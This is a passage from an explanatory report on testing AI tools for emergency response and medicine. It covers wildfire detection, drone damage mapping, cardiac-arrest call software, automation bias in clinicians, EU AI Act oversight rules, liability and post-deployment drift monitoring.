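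Small tests cannot establish a false alarm rate as low as 0.01%. Testers would need 30,000 clear images without a false alarm, by the 3 / n rule. The network would collect that many in half an hour, but all in the same weather. A useful test has to run for weeks and include fog, dust and low sun.

*AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on camera images from 17 fires in 2026. The smoky images were taken 5 to 40 minutes after the smoke became visible. From a single image, the models found the smoke in 51% to 64% of cases. With an earlier image of the same view for comparison, they found it in 55% to 74%, but four of them also gave more false alarms. The other two gave none on the 84 clear images that counted, but this result is still compatible with a false-positive rate of 3.5%, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day on the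 thousand-camera network.

A high overall detection rate can also hide the failures that matter most for early warning. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds* set two small detectors to catch 95% of images with fire or smoke. Both met the target overall, but they caught only 91% to 92% of images with smoke and no flames, which is often how a fire first appears. A fire service should therefore set a separate pass mark for smoke-only images.

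Wildfire detection software can find only fires that a camera can see. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) calculates that, of 817 fires that started in California in 2024, at most 49.8% were within 10 km of a camera in the state's network and at most 92.8% were within 32 km. If software caught 90% of the fires within 10 km and none beyond, the system would catch about 45% of all the fires. The network's planners had used records of earlier fires, including some from 2021 to 2023, to decide where to put cameras, so measuring coverage on those fires instead would overstate how well the network covers new ones.

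Satellites can cover the gaps between cameras, but some pass over only a few times a day. Testers should compare satellite alerts with the fire service's list of fires, so that fires hidden by cloud count as misses. They should also measure the time from each fire's start to the alert.

### When people disagree about damage

Most tests of damage-mapping tools assume that the labels people assigned from aerial images are correct. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from satellite and drone images for 15,814 buildings in three hurricanes. The labels differed for 29% of the buildings, and those from satellite images showed significantly less damage. Drone images are sharper, but labels from either source can be wrong, because floodwater can ruin a house without marking the roof.

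People also disagree when they look at the same image. In *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026), a committee changed 37% of the first labels on satellite images. The committee still changed 21% of the labels after one reviewer had corrected them. Most of the first labelers were high-school students, so experts might have done better. Matching labels like these shows only that a tool agrees with people looking at the same kind of picture.

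After Hurricane Laura struck Louisiana in 2020, people assessing drone images without AI misjudged the damage, and repairable houses were demolished as a result.

Ground inspections provide better evidence. If inspectors visit 200 buildings chosen at random and the tool is right about 85% of them, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The sample has to include buildings that the tool marked as undamaged, or the inspectors won't find the damage it missed.

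### A damage model in two hurricanes

After Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, Florida used CLARKE, a model from Texas A&M University that classifies building damage in drone images. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, first tested it on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that it had not trained on. It scored 0.554 on macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five damage classes. Random guessing scored 0.175.

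In the two hurricanes, the model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing time. The researchers inspected all its output before passing it on, but they did not measure how accurate it was in the hurricanes. They did record what went wrong, which Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) describe in *Challenges and Research Directions*:

- **Slow connections.** It took about a day for the images to reach the model.
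- **Reduced images.** One field team shrank its images to send them faster. The model's labels for the shrunken and full-size versions disagreed for 82.6% of buildings, and the researchers withheld the results.
- **Misplaced outlines.** The building outlines came from an existing map and did not line up with the images. Correcting them changed 39.1% of the labels at one site.
- **Unsuitable files.** Many emergency managers could not easily use the specialist map files, so the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses.

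Manzini, one of CLARKE's developers, says in Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026) that CLARKE produces assessments "in minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours". That may be true of the analysis, but if the images take a day to arrive, an emergency manager will not get a map in minutes. A test should therefore time the whole process from the drone's landing to the decision.

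A newer version was used in a drill in Florida and Missouri on 19 May 2026. In *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report that it processed each map in an average of 3.5 minutes, but uploading a map took about an hour, even though the networks were working normally.

The model labelled 83.4% of buildings correctly (a micro F1 score of 0.834). The researchers call the building tool mature and say it should work well in new places. The drill is weak evidence for this, because only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage. A tool that labelled every building as undamaged could have scored as much as 0.90.

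The road tool did much worse. It marked 35% of the road length as damaged, when the true figure was about 5%, and on one map it marked nearly 80% as destroyed. Shadows, dark tarmac and misplaced road lines caused errors. The researchers concluded that the tool was not ready for use.

Yet *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) reports that practitioners found an earlier version of the road tool useful after Debby and Helene and would tolerate more errors if results came sooner. That preference is reasonable when the alternative is no information, but users can make that trade only if they know the error rate. Of the 91 practitioners who attended CLARKE's formal training, only one asked about the model's evaluation, so user satisfaction is poor evidence of accuracy.

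### Emergency calls

Testers can check software that classifies emergency calls against hospital records. Blomberg and colleagues (2019) ran such software on recordings of 108,607 calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service, 918 of which concerned a cardiac arrest.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Alerts that were right | 20.9% | 33.0% |
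| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |

The software found more cardiac arrests and found them sooner, but about four in five of its alerts were wrong. Testing on recordings also can't show whether dispatchers would act on the alerts. A later randomised trial examined that question. Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2019, so current products may do better, but a call centre still needs test results on its own calls.

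Errors are hardest to find when the software marks a serious call as minor. If no ambulance goes, there may be no record to link to the call. Testers can follow up a random sample of low-priority calls and check whether the patient called again, went to hospital or died within the next few days.

Testers need to score an AI tool separately in each language, and collecting enough calls takes a long time. If a centre takes 100,000 calls a year and 2% are in Spanish, it can expect only about 17 Spanish calls about cardiac arrests a year at Copenhagen's rate. The centre could pool calls with other centres or have native speakers act out past emergency calls, including some where the caller panics or switches languages halfway through. Native speakers also need to check AI translations of public warnings.

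### Drills, lost connections and overload

Manzini and colleagues conclude that drills test an operation well but a model's accuracy poorly, because a drill has no real damage. One remedy is to give the tool images from a past disaster that were not in its training data, while the teams practise everything else as usual. The drill then tests accuracy too, because the organisers already know which buildings were damaged.

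The organisers should also test outages, for example by cutting the internet connection for ten minutes and then for a whole shift, and by running the equipment on backup power. They can check whether staff notice when the tool's information is out of date, because a map that stopped updating three hours ago but still looks normal is more dangerous than a blank screen.

Too many alerts can make a good tool useless. Suppose a dispatcher needs two minutes to check each alert, and a storm raises the number of alerts from 10 an hour to 90. The dispatcher can check only 30 an hour, so after one hour 60 alerts are waiting, and the last of them will wait two hours. Testers can replay the busiest day on record at several times its normal speed and watch how the queue grows. They should include staff in this test, because staff may fall behind even if the software keeps up.

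### RAND's survey of 1,179 products

Products on the US market often depend on things that disasters disrupt. Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, surveyed 1,179 AI products from 717 companies for RAND, a research organisation. The survey, which RAND published in August 2026, found that:

- 78% of the products need a continuous internet connection, 11% can cope with short interruptions and 10% work fully offline
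- 68% of the companies do not publicly advertise round-the-clock technical help
- 62% of the products need technical work to connect them to a buyer's existing systems
- about one in five depends on another product to function
- under 1% carry a claim to either of the two main AI governance standards

A working local connection may not be enough, because most of the products run on the supplier's servers, which can also fail. A buyer should ask where those servers are, since a hurricane that hits the county could also take them offline.

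The two governance standards are ISO/IEC 42001, for which independent auditors can certify a company, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is voluntary and has no certificate. Both concern how an organisation manages AI, so meeting them would not show that a product finds floods or fires accurately. The main consequence of their rarity is that buyers have to examine suppliers themselves.

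The survey relied almost entirely on public information, which the researchers collected partly with language models between October 2025 and March 2026, so a company that does not advertise night-time support may still provide it. More than 40% of the products are general-purpose tools, such as translation services, that were not designed specifically for emergencies, so the percentages may not describe specialist products well. The researchers did not measure how well any product performs, so the survey can help buyers decide what to ask a supplier but not which product to buy.

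### What a small office can test before it buys

Local emergency departments often have only one or two staff, according to StateScoop's *Markle Foundation initiative aims to bring practical AI tools to emergency management*. An office that small cannot run a scientific study, but it can do six checks during a free trial or before it signs a contract:

1. **Replay local events.** Choose five real emergencies and five scares that came to nothing. Give the tool only the data that was available at the time, and ask the supplier whether any of these events were in the training data.
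2. **Run a silent trial.** Continue for at least a month, preferably through a fire or flood season, and count how many alerts a day would have needed a person's attention.
3. **Disconnect it.** Turn off the internet and see what still works, then check whether the tool recovers by itself.
4. **Time the whole process.** Start when the data is collected and stop when the duty manager has something usable.
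5. **Call for help at night.** Ring the supplier's support line at three in the morning on a Sunday.
6. **Give the output to the person who will use it.** If that person cannot open the file or explain what it means, accuracy hardly matters.

Replaying a few events can show that a tool is bad more easily than it can show that a tool is good. If a supplier correctly claims that its tool catches 95% of floods, the tool has only about a 2% chance of missing two or more out of five, so two misses are a good reason to doubt the claim. Catching all five is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because a tool that catches only 55% of floods would do so one time in 20.

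Neighbouring counties can learn more by using the same test and pooling their results, as long as they count a storm that hit all of them as one event. Jensen and colleagues also recommend a national clearinghouse to evaluate products independently and publish guides for buyers. Until one exists, an office can ask the supplier which other emergency departments have used the product in a real disaster, and phone them.

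## Arranging human oversight that catches errors

Most of the tests so far measure the AI alone, but deployers usually rely on an AI and a person together. The pair is safer than the AI alone only if the person catches the AI's errors without rejecting too many of its correct answers.

### Four ways to involve a person

| What the person does | Time | Information | Authority | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
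| Decides first, then sees the AI's answer | A full reading of each case, plus time to settle disagreements | The original data, with the AI's answer hidden until the person records their own | To keep or change the first answer | The heaviest, because the AI saves no work |
| Reviews every output | Enough to examine the case as well as the output | The original data, the output and the AI's known weaknesses | To reject an output without asking permission | Every case, though each may take less time |
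| Handles exceptions | Little on average, but often at short notice | Why the AI referred the case, and a sample of cases it did not refer | To take over the case | Light, with sudden peaks |
| Sets limits in advance | Days or weeks before use | Test results and likely failures | To restrict the system or switch it off | Heavy before use, light afterwards |

A radiologist who decides before seeing the AI's answer cannot be influenced by it, but the two opinions are independent only if the AI also works without seeing the radiologist's answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which a language model gave its diagnoses either before or after the clinician. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a later analysis of 58 of the cases. When the model went second, its output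 included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, despite instructions to reason independently, compared with 3% when it went first.

Reviewing every output works best when checking an answer is much quicker than producing one. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but this won't reveal a cancer that the AI left unmarked. Finding that cancer requires reading the whole image, so radiologists in the MASAI trial were told to read each mammogram before turning on the AI's marks.

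If people review only the cases an AI refers to them, they never see those in which it is confident and wrong, so somebody should regularly check a random sample of the cases it handles alone. Withholding a prediction can also mislead clinicians. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomly assigned 259 clinicians either to see an AI's wrong predictions or to have the system withhold them. Clinicians chose the right treatment 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions and 55% when they did not, a small difference with wide margins of error. But when the AI gave no prediction, clinicians were more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. This happened only among clinicians who had not used AI in practice. A system that withholds a prediction should probably state that this is not evidence about whether the patient is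 ill.

Limits set in advance don't require anyone to be watching when the system acts. The county in the flood example set such a limit by letting the tool add warnings but never cancel them. A fire service could likewise let its smoke-detection software send a drone for a closer look but not let it order an evacuation.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Developers can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

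As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties do not apply yet.

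Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each output. It requires confirmation by two people only for some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. It also sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch. A hospital could therefore formally comply with a trained radiologist, a stop button and written guidance on automation bias, and still not know whether the radiologist catches any of the system's errors.

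### How many cases a person and an AI miss together

Suppose 1,000 women have cancer. An AI misses 10% of the cancers and a radiologist working alone misses 20%. If the pair finds a cancer whenever either of them does, the share they miss together is:

share missed by both = share the AI misses × share of those that the radiologist also misses

An AI misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, and a radiologist misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the radiologist also misses 20 of the AI's 100 missed cancers, so the pair misses 2% of the total. But a faint tumour in dense tissue is hard for both to detect. If the radiologist misses 60 of those 100 cancers, the pair misses 6%, even though neither is less accurate alone.

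Even 6% assumes that the radiologist never dismisses a cancer that the AI has correctly found. If the radiologist dismisses 5% of those 900 cancers, the pair misses another 45:

| Per 1,000 cancers | Missed by both | Found by the AI but dismissed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| Radiologist misses 60% of the AI's misses | 60 | 0 | 6% |
| The same, and dismisses 5% of the AI's correct findings | 60 | 45 | 10.5% |

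In the last row, the radiologist and the AI together miss more cancers than the AI would alone. Including the radiologist might still be worthwhile, for example to reduce false alarms, but the hospital could not justify doing so by the number of cancers found.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a study in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in about 120 of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and in 93 of these (77.5%) the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so automation bias doesn't account for all the shared errors. Only the other 12 had changed from a right answer to a wrong one.

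Telling pathologists to be more vigilant might have prevented some of the 12 changes, but for the other 81 they would probably have needed new information, such as another stain or a specialist's opinion. In the same study, 477 diagnoses were wrong without AI and right with it. The AI was rarely wrong, so these figures do not show what would happen with a weaker one.

### Doctors given wrong advice

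The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that automation bias can lead people to overlook problems a system does not flag and to act on its wrong advice. Most experiments test the second error because researchers can plant wrong advice and count how many people follow it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the results of the best-known experiment in mammography, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms to a standard category of suspicion after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

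| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are very large effects, and experience only partly protected against them. But no real AI was involved, no patient was at risk, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than any clinic would tolerate. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. The experiment shows that suggestions can strongly influence radiologists, but not how often this happens in a screening clinic.

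People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label, so replacing the AI with a colleague's opinion would not remove the problem.

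Training may not stop doctors from relying on incorrect AI recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

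The trial had no group without AI, so it compares good advice with partly bad advice. Some of the gap may be because doctors lacked correct advice in the three altered cases, rather than because they followed the errors. The trial also doesn't show whether an occasionally wrong AI is worse than no AI.

People who make a judgment before seeing an AI's suggestion can still be misled by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer 67 times, 29 times to the right one and 38 times to the wrong one. The study reports the changes to a wrong answer as an automation bias rate of 7%, but that is out of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right. The rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. Time pressure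 did not make changes to a wrong answer more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Some evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies with automation bias used paid online workers or unfamiliar tasks. The evidence was much weaker or absent where experts did something close to their own jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that prepared patients' information for specialists in real consultations, and found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had its help and those of doctors who did not. This counts against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have noticed a wrong summary, because the study did not plant any.

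Better displays may help doctors catch AI errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, with errors planted in the recommendations for three cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both additions together, the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than a model's own errors, since the same cases are often hard for different models.

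Explaining an AI's answers to users is a less reliable remedy for automation bias. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce this bias and can increase trust in wrong answers.

### Colonoscopists before and after AI

A person who works with AI every day may also become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on colonoscopy video but still did some examinations without it. They compared the adenoma detection rate in unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth of a type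 that can become cancer.

The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 experienced doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the fall. The patients might have differed between the two periods, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second, which could have left doctors with less time or energy. Three months is also too short to show a lasting loss of skill. The doctors may just have paid less attention on days when the AI was off. The study did not measure how many patients later developed cancer.

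The result is still a good reason to measure unaided performance. A hospital that expects its doctors to catch the AI's errors, or to carry on when it breaks down, relies on a skill that may be declining. It could schedule some sessions without AI and track the detection rate, provided that patients get at least the standard of care they had before.

### Doctors with AI compared with AI alone

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it had 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

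Part of the reason may be that the doctors did not know how to use the model. The researchers wrote its prompts for the AI-alone test, while the doctors wrote their own. Everett and colleagues' later trial gave 70 clinicians a system that set out where its opinion and theirs agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave it second and 75% with conventional resources. So the design of the collaboration matters, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that clinicians working with the AI still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

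*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a review of 52 healthcare studies, which found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that a clinician and an AI working together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. These pairs did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

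According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a JAMA article from August 2026 went further and suggested that a doctor's supervision may sometimes reduce accuracy. This is now quite plausible for written cases. A doctor who cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones will overrule both, which could lower accuracy, as the calculation above shows. Models have also improved greatly since GPT-4, so there may be fewer errors left for a doctor to correct.

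None of these trials shows that a clinic would be safer without doctors. Written cases have the same weakness as exam questions, because somebody has already decided which facts to include. Some comparisons also handicap the doctors. Medical Economics describes a test in which Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as doctors, but the doctors had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access. A doctor who slightly lowers average accuracy but stops one dangerous prescription in a thousand may be well worth having, and a trial with 50 or 70 clinicians is too small to detect that benefit.

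### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The trial most relevant to emergency response tested the cardiac arrest software described in the previous section. On recorded calls, the software had recognised more arrests than dispatchers did, so showing them its alerts seemed likely to help.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg et al., 2021) describes a trial of machine-learning software that listened to live calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the software suspected a cardiac arrest, random assignment determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

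| | Dispatcher saw the alert | Dispatcher did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant, and dispatchers did not recognise arrests any sooner with the alerts. Even without alerts, dispatchers recognised about nine in ten of the arrests the software flagged, so alerts could help with only the remaining tenth. Only about one in eight alerts was for a confirmed arrest, so a dispatcher could reasonably hesitate to trust them.

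The trial's results are compatible with an improvement of up to about 7 points, which would matter a great deal to patients, so they do not show that alerts are useless. The trial did not test whether a more accurate system, a clearer display or a rule to act on every alert would have worked better, and was not designed to measure survival. It does show that a higher score on recordings is not enough. A call centre that buys such software should run its own comparison of calls with and without alerts, at least until the results are clear.

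### What a hurricane forecaster adds

Google DeepMind's model has recently predicted hurricane tracks better than the official US forecasts, so a forecaster who adjusts its track by hand will often make it worse. This is uncomfortable for a profession that has always adjusted model output, but forecasters have little reason to keep making changes that increase the error.

The model's lead in forecasting a storm's track does not extend to intensity, where forecasters can choose and weigh several models. They can also notice when a run has started with the storm's centre in the wrong place, or when the track jumps between runs for no physical reason. A mayor cannot tell from the track whether the storm surge will cover the only road out at high tide. Someone has to combine the forecast with local knowledge, decide when to issue a warning and explain how uncertain the forecast is.

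Forecast centres can test where forecasters help by saving each forecast before and after the forecaster changes it, and scoring both versions. They should do this separately for a storm's track, intensity, rain and surge. If forecasters' changes make track forecasts worse over several seasons but improve surge forecasts, forecasters should spend their time on surge. The scores would not measure how planners benefit from a track forecast that changes gradually.

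### A check on each decision, or limits set beforehand

Doctors' organisations mostly want a person to keep control of each decision. The American Medical Association, the largest physicians' group in the US, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" and wants physicians to keep leading care. The argument for human control is strongest where the person has information that the AI lacks. For example, a doctor can see that a patient looks much sicker than the test results suggest, and can ask another question.

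In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, Santoro argues against relying on people to step in during a crisis, because they are often too slow and inconsistent, and share the system's biases and incomplete information. One of his examples is software that sends police disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods. Dispatchers who override it call by call would not fix the cause, which lies in the training data and in how the developers defined risk. He wants people to set objectives and limits before deployment, with public accountability for those choices, and then monitor the results.

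Calculating how long human review would take settles part of the dispute. The thousand-camera wildfire network in the previous section produces 1.44 million images a day. At five seconds an image, reviewing them all would take 2,000 hours a day, or 250 people working eight-hour shifts. Nobody will pay for that, so the network needs alert thresholds set beforehand, and people can check only the alerts. A county that decides on an evacuation a few times a year, with hours to spare, can't cite workload as a reason to leave the decision to software.

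Santoro is less convincing when he argues that cues systematic enough to guide responders should go into the model. That is sensible for common cues, but a model needs examples, and disasters produce situations nobody has recorded. A firefighter who sees that a bridge has collapsed knows something that no limit set last year could have covered. Limits, like models, can be wrong because the people who set them did not foresee what would happen.

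In most systems, people should set limits in advance for actions that are frequent, urgent or easy to reverse, and decide case by case on those that are rare, slow and serious. The hardest decisions are both urgent and serious, such as whether an emergency call involves a cardiac arrest. For these, a deployer should set a default in advance and let the dispatcher depart from it. The default might be to start resuscitation instructions whenever the alert and the caller's answers suggest cardiac arrest.

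Where a deployer relies on a person, a good test from Cockburn is whether that person could "competently, reliably, and authoritatively change the outcome". A nurse who can see that an alert is wrong but needs a consultant's signature to cancel it fails the test, however well trained.

### Who answers for errors

The same disagreement appears in arguments over who is responsible when an AI harms a patient. In October 2026, groups representing hospitals and doctors urged the FDA to hold developers accountable for generative AI devices, Vaidya reported. Many hospitals lack the resources to evaluate or monitor AI tools, according to Healthcare Dive.

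In an issue brief described in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA gives separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations, not to developers alone. The AMA objects to making doctors the last barrier against harm when they have little control over how AI is built and deployed.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November the AMA called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It thinks a hospital or insurer that requires doctors to use a product should be responsible for harmful errors. One of its examples is an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete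 laboratory results, which the doctor has no way to check.

Contracts can shift responsibility from developers to doctors. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A hospital should look for such a clause before it signs, since the clause can let the developer use even a doctor's brief look at the screen as a legal defence.

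The AMA is right that responsibility should follow control. A doctor cannot inspect the training data, and a developer cannot stop a hospital from giving each doctor 20 seconds per case. But the protection for doctors would depend heavily on what "used as intended" means. If the instructions tell the doctor to check every output independently, a doctor who misses an error may not have used the product as intended, and would then lose the protection when it was needed. Protecting doctors whether or not they checked would remove one of their reasons to check. A workable rule would probably have to depend on whether a competent doctor, with the time and information available, could have caught the error, and tests of oversight can provide evidence of that.

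### Planting known errors

Airport security has long tested how well screeners spot rare dangers. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Deployers of AI can similarly test reviewers by planting wrong outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Real errors are too rare to provide this evidence quickly. A radiologist who reads 10,000 screening mammograms a year will see about 60 cancers. If the AI misses 10% of them, the radiologist will encounter about six of its misses that year, and may not learn which they were for years. Planting one case in every 200 readings would provide 50 a year.

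A screening service could run the test like this:

1. **Collect real misses.** Use past mammograms in which the AI missed a cancer that doctors later confirmed, and show them with the AI's original output. Errors invented for the test may be too easy to spot.
2. **Protect patients.** Keep planted cases separate from patient records, and remove them before anyone sends a letter or books an appointment.
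3. **Tell the staff.** Radiologists should know that planted cases exist but not when they will appear, and the service should not use the results to punish individuals.
4. **Keep the cases rare.** People who expect errors look harder. Even one in 200 is far more than the real rate, so the results will probably flatter the radiologists.
5. **Compare with unaided reading.** Give the same images, without any AI output, to similar radiologists.

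Suppose ten radiologists each see 50 planted cancers that the AI missed, and together they catch 200 of the 500, or 40%. Their miss rate is then 60%, the figure that gave 6% in the calculation above. The margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points, or a little more because radiologists vary in skill. If radiologists without AI catch 50% of the same cases, the AI's output accounts for about 10 of the 60 percentage points of misses, and the difficulty of the images accounts for the other 50. Hiding the AI's answer until the radiologist has decided might recover the 10 points. Catching the rest would require another kind of test, such as ultrasound.

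The service should also plant false alarms and findings that look doubtful but are correct, to test whether radiologists reject only the wrong outputs. Otherwise a radiologist could pass the test by rejecting every output.

Emergency services can plant errors more safely in a drill than during live work. The county could run a drill at three in the morning with the usual night staff, showing the duty manager a 5% chance of flooding while the river gauge reads close to the top of the bank. A handful of drills won't give a reliable estimate of the percentage of errors staff catch, but even one may reveal that the manager has no login for the gauge or thinks that only the director can overrule the tool.

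If reviewers miss too many planted errors, the deployer can give them more time, change the display or choose another arrangement, then repeat the test. If they still catch almost none, the deployer should not count them as a safeguard in the safety case, and the AI has to meet its pass marks without their help.

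## Monitoring, updates and fallback

A system that passed every test before launch can still get worse as hospitals buy new scanners, the mix of patients shifts and developers release new versions. Drift is the engineering term for a change in a system's inputs or performance after deployment. It is hard to detect in medicine, where outcomes can take years to appear. A deployer also needs to know what staff will do when the AI is switched off.

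### What to watch while the truth is unknown

A breast screening service can monitor four things, listed here in the order they become available: the incoming images, the share of scans the AI flags, how often readers disagree with the AI, and confirmed diagnoses.

Staff should first check that images reach the AI. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a 2023 study at NHS Grampian in Scotland, where an old coding error ended mammographers' computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity. As a result, images from 4,992 women (29%) never reached the AI. The AI's exclusion criteria ruled out another 1,260 examinations, so it read fewer than two-thirds of the eligible women's mammograms. A daily count of images sent and results returned would reveal such a coding fault almost immediately.

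The images can change too. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 systems, most of those in the UK screening programme, and found that settings differed between sites and that software versions changed over time. The audit did not test whether these differences affect any AI. Each image file records many of these details, so a service can set up an automatic alert for changes to an X-ray machine's software.

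The share of scans the AI flags is available every week. Suppose a service screens 1,000 women a week and the AI normally flags 4% of scans. The weekly share will vary by chance, with a standard error (the typical size of that variation) of √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), or 0.62 percentage points. Control limits set three standard errors either side of 4% are about 2.1% and 5.9%. If nothing has changed, the weekly share will fall outside these limits only about once in seven years, so any week when it does deserves an investigation.

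With limits this wide, small changes take a long time to detect. If the true rate rose to 6%, the service would probably notice within a week or two, but a rise to 5% would take about nine weeks on average. A second chart of four-week totals helps because its limits are narrower, at about 3.1% and 4.9%. A clinic with only 100 scans a week has an upper weekly limit of 9.9%, so even if its flag rate doubled, the weekly results would usually stay within the limits.

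The formula assumes that weeks differ only by chance. But some weeks include more women attending for the first time, whom readers recall more often, so a service should check the limits against several months of its own data.

A steady flag rate is also poor evidence that the AI still finds cancer. If 6 of the 1,000 women have cancer and sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the AI will flag on average 0.6 fewer women a week, out of about 40, a drop too small to see on a chart.

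How often users disagree with the AI can also suggest, within days, that its performance has changed. If radiologists start to overrule twice as many of its flags, the AI may have become worse. A fall in disagreement is harder to interpret, because the AI may have improved or the radiologists may have begun to copy it. Checking whether radiologists catch deliberately planted errors can help to distinguish the two.

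Only confirmed diagnoses can show that sensitivity has fallen. The number of cancers needed to detect a fall from 90% to 80% is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 85

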